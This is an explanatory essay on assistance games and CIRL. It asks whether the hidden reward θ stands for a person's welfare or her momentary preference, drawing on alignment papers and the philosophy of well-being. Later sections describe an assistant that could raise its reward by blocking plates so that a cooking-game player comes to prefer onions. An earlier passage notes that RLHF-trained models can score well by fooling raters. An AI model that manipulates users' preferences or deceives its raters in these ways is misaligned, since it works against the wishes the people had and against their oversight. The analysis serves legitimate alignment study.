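# What the hidden reward in an assistance game stands for: welfare or momentary preference

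## Assistance games and their hidden reward

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players, a person and an AI assistant, who share a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict. But the assistant has to work out what the person wants from what the person does, while also being useful. Researchers use the model to study value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want from them, without assuming that anyone can write the goal down beforehand.

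The goal takes the form of a reward, a number that both players receive at every step. The rule that produces this number depends on a parameter, θ (theta), which the assistant cannot observe. The mathematics does not specify what θ stands for in an actual person. It could be what is good for her on the whole or what she feels like having this evening. The theorems about assistance games hold either way, but whether a real person meets their assumptions depends heavily on what one takes θ to be.

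### The definition and a round of play

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work has largely kept. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI, in which an actor in some state picks an action, collects a reward and lands in a new state. To this they added a second actor, who does not know the reward function. The ingredients are:

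- a set S of states of the world;
- two sets of actions, A_P for the person and A_A for the assistant, which may differ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_P, a_A), the probability of each next state s′ when the players take actions a_P and a_A in state s;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters and, for each θ in it, a reward function R_θ(s, a_P, a_A);
- a prior P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
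- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for what a player does in each situation, given what that player knows. The person's policy may depend on θ; the assistant's may depend only on what it has seen. The two policies together have a single score, the expected value of

R_θ(first step) + γ R_θ(second step) + γ² R_θ(third step) + …

and the optimal pair of policies is the pair with the highest score. It is the best the players could do if they could agree on everything before the person learned θ, which real people and real machines cannot.

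For example, Mira chooses between coffee and tea each evening. She often craves coffee, but she loses sleep when she drinks it. An assistant in her kitchen sees what she reaches for and can help with the drink. The game then proceeds in the following order.

1. Before the first evening, chance draws θ from the prior. Mira learns θ and the assistant does not.
2. In the evening both players see the state of the world: what is in the cupboard, how late it is, how Mira slept last night.
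3. Mira acts. She takes down the coffee or the tea.
4. The assistant sees this, revises its estimate of θ, and acts in turn: it grinds the beans, boils the water, or keeps out of the way.
5. Both players receive the same reward, and the world moves on to the state in which the next evening begins.

In the 2016 definition, the players choose at the same time, then see each other's choices. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first, as here, so the assistant can already respond to tonight's choice.

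An older version of the idea appears in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which develops a 2007 conference paper of the same title by Fern and colleagues. It describes an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal it cannot see, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer, and acts to help her reach it in fewer steps. The paper calls this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A fixed policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense", generates the person's actions, so only the assistant makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a decision-maker too and called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. They treat the older model as the special case in which θ encodes a goal state. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*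 (2021), treats assistance games as a wider class and CIRL as its base case, with one person, one assistant and a θ that is "static and private" to the person.

### Belief and noisy choice

The assistant's estimate of θ is its belief, a probability distribution b over the members of Θ. It begins as the prior and changes by Bayes' rule. When the person does a in state s, the assistant computes

new b(θ) = b(θ) × π(a | s, θ) / Z

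where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with parameter θ would do a in that state, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. Probability flows towards those values of θ under which the action was to be expected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant need carry nothing else in its head: there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief. They did so by converting the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden and the planner must infer it. (The conversion helps less than one would hope, although Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor from the cost.)

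Bayes' rule only moves probability among the members of Θ, so an assistant can't learn the true θ from observation if Θ doesn't contain it. In a June 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell traced many failures of real systems to features that the designers left out in this way. His example was Facebook, whose systems measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. A designer who gives Mira's assistant a Θ containing only degrees of liking for coffee and tea has also left out her sleep, and so has taken a position on what θ stands for, perhaps without noticing.

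The update also needs π, a model of how behaviour depends on θ. Perfect rationality would be a brittle choice, since a single slip by the person would then drive the probability of the true θ to zero. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_θ(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

Here Q_θ(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. As β approaches 0, every action becomes equally likely. As β grows without limit, the person picks only the best actions, with ties split evenly. The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on β times the difference in their values. If one of two options is better by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent of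 the time. The more value a mistake would lose, the less often the person makes it. Fern and colleagues used the same formula as a first guess about the person, which their assistant then corrects as it watches her.

The formula allows any amount of noise in a person's choices, but for any positive β it assumes that she is more likely to pick the better of two options. Someone who usually picks the worse one would systematically mislead the assistant, which would become more certain of the wrong θ the more it observed her.

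A large β does not always help the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a navigation game in which a person steers a robot across a grid and the robot infers which places she values. They varied β, which sets how close to optimal the robot assumes her steering to be, and the robot did best at an intermediate value. When it assumed random steering, it learned nothing, and when it assumed perfect steering, it could not distinguish between the many values of θ that predicted the same path.

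Lazarski and Fernández Fisac quantify this with a building game in which the person wants one of two shapes, A or B. For A, the only good move is to put a block at the side, while for B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. If the assistant assumes she is working alone and gave A a prior probability of b, it can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however large a β it assumes. If b was below one third, the result stays below one half, and the assistant goes on to build B whatever the person does. This limit disappears when the assistant expects her to choose her moves partly to inform it. What an assistant can learn about θ therefore depends on its model of the person as well as on how sensibly she behaves.

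### Why the assistant does not learn the reward first

A simpler plan is to find out what the person wants and then optimise it. Inverse reinforcement learning does the first part by inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults with using it for assistance. One is that a robot that watches a person get up, wash and drink coffee, and then adopts the inferred reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the robot should instead make the coffee the next morning while the person is washing her face. To get this behaviour, the designer has to define the robot's objective as reward for the person, which is easy to do.

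The other, deeper fault is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person behaves as if no one were watching. Someone who knows that a machine will act on what it sees has reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies. The person makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each only 1.00, so a person who ignored the assistant would make staples. The assistant would then add 90 more, for 92 staples worth 46.92 in all. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at first, but the assistant concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Making one of each gives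 the higher total whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Because she and the assistant share the same reward, she has a reason to teach it her preferences without being told to.

The person accepts a small loss now to teach the assistant because θ will be the same when the assistant starts work. If the person's tastes might change in between, the lesson could be out of date by then.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training general AI assistants, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements and then train the model to give answers that score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that a model can score well by fooling the people who rate it, and that scoring answers one at a time gives it little reason to ask what an unclear request meant. In an assistance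 game, a rating is evidence about θ, like anything else the person does, and the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person into giving a high one.

This advantage is real, but it presupposes that there is a θ behind the ratings and that the assistant has a decent account of how the two are connected. Laidlaw and colleagues name an accurate model of the person as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games at all. Their results show how much an assistant can do when the connection is clear. They built a game in Minecraft in which θ is the plan of a house, one of more than 10^400 possible plans, and trained an assistant to help a builder who can see the plan. A simulated builder alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71 per cent of the house. With the assistant, the builder needed 158 such actions and the pair finished 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly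 fewer actions with the assistant. This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved well enough to be useful. It is little evidence of what θ is outside Minecraft, because players in the game receive θ as a plan that stays fixed until the round ends.

### What the standard model assumes about θ

Four assumptions about the hidden reward are standard:

1. Chance draws θ once, and θ stays fixed for the whole game.
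2. The person knows θ from the start. This is the observation assumption.
3. The person acts on θ at least noisily well, as in the Boltzmann formula.
4. Both players receive the reward that θ determines.

The last of these makes the game one of assistance, so dropping it would make little sense. The other three are modelling choices, and researchers have relaxed each of them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the person have a different θ in every round. They require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins, so that the assistant cannot change what the person will later want, and they prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits without that restriction. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who must learn from experience what she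 likes. Malik and colleagues relax the assumption that the person is rational.

Together, the first three assumptions justify the assistant's calculation. Because θ is fixed, the assistant can pool a month of Mira's choices as evidence about the same thing. Each choice is evidence about θ, rather than about her habits or what was at the front of the cupboard, because she knows θ and acts on it.

The strength of the assumption that θ is fixed also depends on how long the game lasts, which is easy to overlook because the symbol stays the same. In the model of Fern and colleagues, the goal holds for one episode, such as cooking a dish or opening a folder, and a new goal is drawn for the next. It is reasonable to assume that a person looking for a folder wants it until she finds it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a broader aim. They introduce their game with King Midas and the long-term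 relationship between AI and humanity, and they write of aligning a system's values with those of the people around it. If the game runs for years, a fixed θ is a substantial claim about the person.

### Two readings of θ

In the 2021 interview, Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how realistic it is that the person observes θ at the start, and how bad it is if she does not. Hadfield-Menell answered that it depends on what one imagines θ to capture, and described two possibilities.

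Under the welfare reading, θ is "kind of a welfare function" in the moral philosopher's sense, a fixed description of what we would really want the system to do overall. He thought this a reasonable use of the model. But the connection between such a θ and what people do "might be incredibly complicated", and it may no longer be reasonable to say that the person observes θ at the start. Under the momentary-preference reading, θ is more like how someone is feeling from day to day. Then the claim that θ is fixed "is just wrong", but the usual assumptions about behaviour become "a bit more reasonable". Because this θ changes during the game, it needs a time index, with θ_t standing for what the person wants at time t.

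Hadfield-Menell made these remarks in a conversation and offered no proof or data for them. He said that the welfare function leads to "a lot of complexity in the policy", but not whether he meant the person's policy, the assistant's or both. Still, he is the first author of the paper that defined the game, and he recognized that the game is simplified. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that the assistance game we are really in has many people and rewards that change.

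If he is right, the standard assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The assistant needs a θ that stays fixed long enough to learn and that also shows in behaviour, and neither reading straightforwardly offers both. Welfare plausibly stays fixed, but people are less likely to know their welfare and reliably act on it. Momentary preference is easier to see in behaviour, because people mostly know what they want right now and go after it, but those wants do not last. The two readings therefore need to be compared on how hard they make the best policy to find and follow, and on how believable they leave the assumptions about how people behave. The comparison also affects what an assistant should do when a person's preferences change, and in which cases it should simply do as she asks.

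The two readings disagree about Mira's evenings. On the momentary-preference reading, when she takes down the coffee at nine o'clock, she plainly shows the assistant what θ_t is, and it should start grinding. By two in the morning she is lying awake and wishes she had had tea, but that is a later θ_t, and the assistant served the earlier one correctly. On the welfare reading, there was only one θ, which gives some weight to both her sleep and her pleasure in coffee. The craving was not part of it, so an assistant that treated her reaching for the tin as conclusive evidence of what was good for her may have misread her.

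## The hidden reward read as welfare

On the welfare reading, θ determines a function W_θ that takes in a situation or a whole life and returns how good it is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry illustrates the difference between being good and being good for someone with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Likewise, a donation may be right and good for those who receive it, while it remains an open question whether it was good for the donor. An assistant that serves Mira's welfare tries to bring about the evenings, and ultimately the life, that W_θ scores highest.

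An assistance game assigns a reward to each step, not to a whole life. The standard way to score a whole life is to let W_θ be the discounted sum of rewards that the two players already maximise. This choice takes sides in several disputes about welfare. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per evening, an hour of sleep a year from now counts for about 2.6 per cent of an hour tonight. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which the person always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. Someone who cares so little about next year is not living such a life.

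Adding up reward over time steps causes trouble even without a discount. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. If a superb year scores 100 and a barely good one scores 1, the second life has the higher total once it passes 5,000 years. Parfit thought the fifty years better. Some philosophers also hold that a life that improves is better than one with the same years in reverse order. An undiscounted sum gives the two lives equal scores, and any discount factor γ below 1 gives the declining life the higher score.

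*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward can depend on the past only if each state records whatever is relevant from the past. The definition of the game allows such states, though they make the planning problem larger.

### What θ would contain

What goes into θ depends on what welfare is, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

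Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and John Stuart Mill added that some are of higher quality. Bentham's rule is the same for everyone, so θ would hold what differs between people, such as how much Mira enjoys coffee at nine and how much she minds lying awake at two. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user whatever experiences she most values while she believes them to be real. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake even if you considered only your own good. If they are right, giving a capable assistant a purely hedonistic θ is dangerous, because the assistant could earn a high reward by deceiving Mira in ways she enjoys.

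Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The simplest version counts only present desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it with the example of an angry adolescent who, forbidden to go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger. Another version counts all the desires of a lifetime, and Parfit offers a case against it. Someone injects you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, and every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. The drug greatly increases the total of your satisfied desires, yet it's hard to believe that your life has improved.

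Parfit's remedy was to count only global preferences, which concern some part of one's life considered as a whole, or one's whole life. Your preference not to be an addict then decides whether addiction would be good for you. But global preferences can rest on ignorance. In the encyclopedia's example, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no conception of the alternatives, though one of them might have been better for him. This is a reason to count informed desires, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi made the same distinction between manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, and true preferences, which a person would have with full information, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to choosing well. On this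 account, θ represents a ranking of possible lives that Mira may never have made.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, θ would contain the items on the list and their weights. If the list is the same for everyone, θ is not private to the person, and a wise friend could know it better than she does. That weakens the reason for building the game around her knowledge. Hybrid theories restore some of that reason, because they count an item on the list as good for the person only when she also enjoys or wants it.

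### What welfare is easily confused with

A task goal is narrower than welfare, although the same game can model both. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether the game was meant for a specific task, such as designing a computer chip, or for an AI that learns everything a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell said both, and that the difference is mainly in what the assistant can do and where it works, not in the person's reward function. A kitchen assistant can therefore serve Mira's welfare while learning only the small part of it that drinks affect. The danger is mistaking success at the task for success at serving her welfare as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people who rate AI outputs usually judge "goodness-of-a-kind", for instance how well an answer follows the instructions. By that standard, an espresso recipe can be excellent even if drinking espresso at midnight would be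 bad for Mira.

A person's stated wants and choices are evidence about her welfare, but they can mislead. Ignorance or haste causes some of the error, but not all of it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) discusses a woman who always splits money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty otherwise, but who wishes someone else would decide and give her all of it.

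A person's preferences about her own preferences may be no better a guide to her welfare. Mira may crave coffee and wish that she didn't. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds no principled reason to say that such a wish expresses a person's real good and the craving does not. She can resolve the conflict by changing either one, and someone who wishes she preferred Handel to television talent shows might do better to drop the snobbery. In a sharper example from Parfit, a person in great pain wants the pain to stop and would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. A theory that ignored unwanted desires would imply that her pain is not bad for her.

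Some preferences do not concern one's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured without Parfit's ever hearing of it. Parfit's preference is satisfied, but his own life goes no better. The economist Amartya Sen made a related point about choice. If another person's suffering upsets you, helping him may be good for you too, but you may also help because you think the suffering is wrong, even though it leaves you worse off. Sen called this commitment. The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences. Preferences rank options by everything a person takes into account, including moral considerations. They are evidence of welfare when people are judging what is good for themselves and are competent to judge it.

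This last distinction shows that the welfare reading, as Hadfield-Menell stated it, is ambiguous. He described θ both as a kind of welfare function and as what we would really want the system to do overall. Suppose Mira wants to give a tenth of her income to strangers, and the gift will make her own life slightly worse. An assistant that serves what she wants overall sends the money, while one that serves her welfare in the strict sense has a reason not to. Few people would want the second assistant, so a sensible designer who adopts the welfare reading will probably let θ include what the person cares about beyond her own life. But then θ is no longer purely an account of what is good for her.

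### The argument that θ stays fixed

What is good for Mira plainly varies. At thirty she sleeps well after a late coffee and at sixty she doesn't. The case for a fixed θ grants this and locates the variation elsewhere:

1. How good something is for a person depends on her circumstances, including her age, mood and tastes.
2. Some rule states this dependence: it takes in the circumstances and returns how good the thing is for her.
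3. Whatever changes over time can go into the circumstances, so the rule itself need not change.
4. θ describes the rule, and the state of the world describes the circumstances.
5. Therefore θ can stay fixed while what is good for her varies.

Suppose the rule scores a drink by the pleasure it gives minus twice the hours of sleep lost. At thirty, Mira gets 3 units of pleasure from coffee and loses one hour of sleep, for a score of 1. At sixty, she gets the same pleasure but loses two hours, for a score of −1, so the advice changes even though θ stays the same.

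Pettigrew illustrates the idea with ice cream. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, and on Monday a friend asks which flavour to deliver on Friday. He should obviously ask for chocolate. On this analysis, his values stay the same even though his tastes change, because he always values the pleasure of eating, which he gets from sorbet on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays.

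The argument depends on premise 3, which comes close to being true by definition, since one can move anything that changes into the circumstances and call the remainder the rule. Two conditions keep it from being empty. The remaining rule has to be a believable account of what is good for the person, and the assistant has to be able to work with the result. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because in the standard game both players see the state, and the assistant can't observe Mira's mood as it can the contents of her cupboard. If her mood belongs to the state, the assistant faces a second hidden quantity that, unlike θ, changes.

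Hedonism and objective list theories meet the first condition easily. If pleasure or friendship is good for people, it was good for Mira at twenty and will be good for her at eighty. A few philosophers think that children and adults need different theories of welfare, but a single theory can count age among the circumstances. Desire theories meet the condition less easily, because they take their standard from the person's own values, which change.

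### When values change

A defender of the fixed θ can reply that such changes mostly reflect learning. A person who goes off coffee has found out what she liked all along, and her informed preferences haven't changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution but argue that it fails for genuine changes of value, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They also cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on people whose preferences adapt to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression. It would be odd to say that someone who has come to want little in this way now knows better what is good for her.

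Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and with these values she would find the conservation job fairly satisfying and police work frustrating. But people's values tend to shift towards those of their workplace, and after some years in the police she would value conformity much more and be slightly more satisfied than she would ever be in conservation.

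The natural candidate for something Aneri values throughout, as Pettigrew values the pleasure of eating, is getting what she prefers. The rule would then score each moment by how far she gets what she prefers at that moment, and add up the scores. This rule never changes, so it could serve as θ. Pettigrew thinks that it gives bad advice. Under it, Aneri should join the police, and people in general should remake their values whenever the new ones would be easier to satisfy, regardless of what they value now. It also gives the wrong result for Chinara, a would-be novelist who longs to have written a book, doesn't much care for writing one, and will stop caring about the achievement once it is done. She never gets what she wants at the moment she wants it, so the project counts as worthless under the rule, though it would be perfectly reasonable for her to write.

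Past desires raise a further difficulty. Parfit described someone who always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. Pettigrew gives the similar example of Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but now wants only to study particle physics. She receives offers to do both on the same day. If her past desires count in proportion to how long she had them, joining the band may count as better for her, even though it goes against everything she now cares about. Parfit suspected that this was a weakness in theories that count past desires. But if past desires do not count at all, even a desire she held for decades stops counting on the day she gives it up.

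The hardest cases for a fixed ranking are those where the choice itself changes the values used to judge it. Cheragh wants to write a novel that would meet her present standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered; if she doesn't, she will wish she had. Pettigrew compares her case to one about marriage in Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). In other cases, whichever option a person chooses, they will then prefer it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who prefers to remain childless but who would, after adopting, prefer life with the child.

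A person's later approval of a choice is poor evidence of welfare. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child and be glad she didn't wait. She should still wait, but an assistant that judged its advice by her later gladness could not advise her to.

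### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of selves, one for each time, and to average their values. In his blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* he likens himself to a corporate entity whose members have different values. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)], with the sum running over all states s.

A state s is a complete course of events, including the person's values at each time. U₁(s) is how highly her self at the first time values s, U₂(s) is how highly her self at the second time values it, and so on. The weights α are at least zero, sum to one, and may differ from state to state. P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses a. Only her present beliefs count, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true and her present beliefs already use the evidence she has. Her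 selves' values have no such shared aim, so a self whose values were left out would have a complaint.

With invented numbers, Aneri's choice looks like this:

| Option | Value to her present self | Value to her later self |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 6 |
| Police | 2 | 7 |

Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α that of her later self. Conservation scores 6 whatever α is, since her values don't change if she chooses it. Joining the police scores 2α + 7(1 − α), or 7 − 5α. With equal weights that is 4.5, so she should choose conservation. Joining the police scores higher only if her present self gets less than a fifth of the weight.

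This also shows that, on a desire theory, θ stays fixed only if the weights on Aneri's different selves do. Each self has different values, but with fixed weights their average is a single function that scores her possible lives the same way every year, and it can serve as W_θ. Now suppose her current self always gets a weight of 0.9. Before the decision, the police life scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5, well below conservation's 6. Some years into the job, the same life scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5 and ranks above conservation. Only the point from which she judges the two lives has changed. People tend to favour their current self, so a fixed θ requires a more impartial view of one's own life than most people take.

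The sum requires a common scale for the utilities of a person's different selves, and behaviour doesn't supply one. Multiplying one self's utilities by ten leaves all of that self's choices unchanged but can reverse how the sum ranks the options. In the Boltzmann model, someone who cares twice as much and chooses half as reliably behaves as before, so an assistant that watched Aneri before and after her training could not tell whether her values had become stronger or her choices more reliable. Pettigrew also concedes that the verdict can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. He would describe them finely enough to include everything that any of her selves ever cares about, which would be hard for whoever has to write down Θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that a person is a practical unity and not just a collection of moments.

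The claim that "welfare does not change" follows quite readily from hedonism or an objective list theory, but it follows from a desire theory only if we add timeless weights, which are controversial. This does not refute the welfare reading.

### Whether the person knows her own welfare

Each account of welfare gives a different reason why the person may not observe θ, as the game assumes she does. On hedonism, she may not know how much she would enjoy something she has never tried. On an informed-desire theory, θ depends by definition on facts that she may lack. On an objective-list theory, she may be wrong about what belongs on the list, which philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years. On Pettigrew's account, she would need to know what she will value as a parent or a police officer before she has become one.

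In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper that defined the game, asks readers to imagine two films, each showing in full detail a future life they might lead, and to say which life they would prefer. Preferences in this sense rank whole lives and cover everything the person cares about, however far in the future. They resemble Parfit's global preferences, except that the person is fully informed about each life. Because they can include the good of other people, they fit the broader version of the welfare reading, under which the assistant would send Mira's donation.

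No one can actually watch the films, and a person who could choose correctly after watching both might have no idea beforehand which life she would pick. Even if she guessed well, she would still have to work out which of tonight's actions leads to that life. Russell admits that people can be uncertain about their own preferences. He had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, and did not know whether he would like it. Whole-life preferences as he describes them are thus a plausible target for an assistant, but the person is unlikely to observe them before play begins. Mira knows better than anyone how coffee tastes to her, but an assistant with a month of sleep records may know better than she does how a cup at nine will affect her sleep.

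## The hidden reward read as momentary preference

On the momentary-preference reading, θ describes what a person wants at a given moment, such as whether Mira wants coffee at nine in the evening. She usually knows this, though she may have no idea which of two whole lives she would choose. By contrast, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Hadfield-Menell said that the basic model makes the simplest possible assumptions, including a static set of preferences, which he equated with the person's welfare. A want for coffee comes and goes, so on the momentary-preference reading the game needs a rule for how θ changes.

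### The law of change

Let θ_t be what the person wants at step t. The law of change is a conditional probability,

P(θ_{t+1} | θ_t, s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state of the world and a_t is the pair of actions that the person and the assistant take at step t. It gives the probability of each possible next preference, given the present one, the circumstances and what the two players have just done. The standard game is the special case in which θ_{t+1} always equals θ_t.

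In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define a planning model with a law of this kind. Only the AI system acts in the model, and a single joint law, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), governs how both the world and the person change. They call θ the person's cognitive state and let it cover anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions.

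The most obvious way to score such a game is to let each step count by the preference the person has at that step:

R_{θ_1}(first step) + γ R_{θ_2}(second step) + γ² R_{θ_3}(third step) + …

The assistant's calculation also gains a stage. Bayes' rule still turns tonight's choice into a new belief about tonight's want, but the assistant then has to carry that belief forward:

forecast for tomorrow(θ′) = Σ P(θ′ | θ, s_t, a_t) × new b(θ), with the sum running over all θ in Θ.

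Suppose Mira wants either coffee or tea each evening, and her preference carries over to the next evening with probability 0.9. If the assistant knows for certain that she wants coffee tonight, it should assign a probability of 90 per cent to her wanting coffee tomorrow, 82 per cent the day after and about 60 per cent a week from now. After a month, knowing what she wanted tonight barely helps the assistant predict what she wants.

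In practice the assistant sees only her choices. Suppose the reward for the drink she wants is 1 higher than for the other and β = 1, so that she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and the assistant starts out undecided. If θ is fixed, ten evenings of coffee in a row give odds of about 22,000 to one that she is a coffee drinker. If her wants carry over from one evening to the next with probability 0.9, the assistant can never be more than 94 per cent sure that she wants coffee tonight, or 85 per cent sure that she will want it tomorrow, however long the run of coffee. Because her wants can change, it has to keep watching her choices for as long as the game lasts.

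### What can change a preference

Some preferences drift on their own. The law then reduces to P(θ_{t+1} | θ_t), so Mira's taste changes regardless of what is in the cupboard or what anyone does. The assumption that θ stays fixed fails, so the assistant can no longer treat a month of choices as evidence about a single value of θ. The observation assumption needs weakening too, since Mira can know each evening what she wants that evening but can't know in January what she will want in March. The rest of the game still works fairly well, because she still acts on a preference she has and neither player can influence the next one.

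Preferences also change with circumstances, including what the person has just done. Carroll and colleagues give an example based on *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a player can put onions into pots or deliver plates of finished soup. On top of the score, each onion is worth θ_t to the player and each plate 1 − θ_t, with θ_t between 0 and 1. Doing a job makes her like it more. After an onion, θ_t moves halfway to 1, and after a plate it halves. If she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates, and then handles three onions, θ_t rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875.

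This reading also causes a problem for the usual model of behaviour, the Boltzmann formula, which uses a single θ to value everything that follows an action. If picking up an onion changes what she will enjoy, she could value the later rewards by her present tastes or by her future ones. These can lead to different choices tonight, and the assistant cannot tell from the formula which to expect.

In the same kitchen, the robot can stand in front of the plates. The player still wants a high score, so she picks up onions instead, and after a while she prefers them. Each dish needs three onions and only one plate, so a devoted onion carrier can earn up to 2 points more per dish than a devoted plate carrier. If the hidden reward counts each moment by the preference she has at that moment, the robot has a reason to block the plates.

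The standard definition takes for granted that θ comes from outside the game and that neither player's actions affect it. That assumption fails in this case. Both players still receive the same reward, so their interests still formally coincide. But the assistant can now raise the reward by changing what the person wants, so sharing a reward no longer guarantees that the assistant serves the wants she had at the start.

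A designer can't prevent an assistant from influencing Mira's preferences by deleting its action from the law that governs how they change. An assistant that puts the coffee tin at the front of the cupboard every morning changes only the state, but the state then affects her preferences. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence catches such indirect routes because it compares whole histories of preferences. Their baseline, which they call the natural evolution, is the probability distribution over the histories that would arise if the system did nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. The definition covers both welcome and unwelcome influence, so a good piano teacher counts as well as a manipulator. It also requires specifying what doing nothing means, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard in practice. If an assistant has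 run Mira's kitchen for years, switching itself off might change her habits more than anything else it could do.

### How long a preference has to last

Most preferences last for some time, and if a task ends before the preference changes, the assistant can treat θ as fixed while it works and expect a new θ for the next task. This is safer the shorter the task is compared with how long the preference lasts. If a preference has a probability c of changing at each step, it stays the same for n steps with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. Someone who builds a house in 200 actions and changes her mind about it once in a thousand actions, on average, will keep her original plan to the end 82 per cent of the time. If she changes her mind once in a hundred actions, this falls to 13 per cent.

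Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant relies on this separation of timescales, because each episode has a single goal house, which changes only between episodes. Some of the assistant's most useful behaviour depends on the goal staying fixed. In one case, it built the walls too tall, the person broke one of the blocks, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest of the extra blocks. That inference is sound if the plan was always the same and the assistant had misjudged it. If the person might have been changing her mind as she built, the broken block could also mean that she had liked the tall walls until a moment ago, or that she wanted a gap in that one place.

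Ananthakrishnan and colleagues shorten the task to one action and one response, after which θ may take any other value. The assistant can still learn what the person's actions mean, which stays the same from round to round. Her policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each action, so they can settle on a code even if nobody can predict the next message. Mira's wants could be erratic and the assistant could still learn that the red tin on the counter means "grind the beans". Unlike the Minecraft assistant during play, it also sees the reward at the end of each round, which helps it learn.

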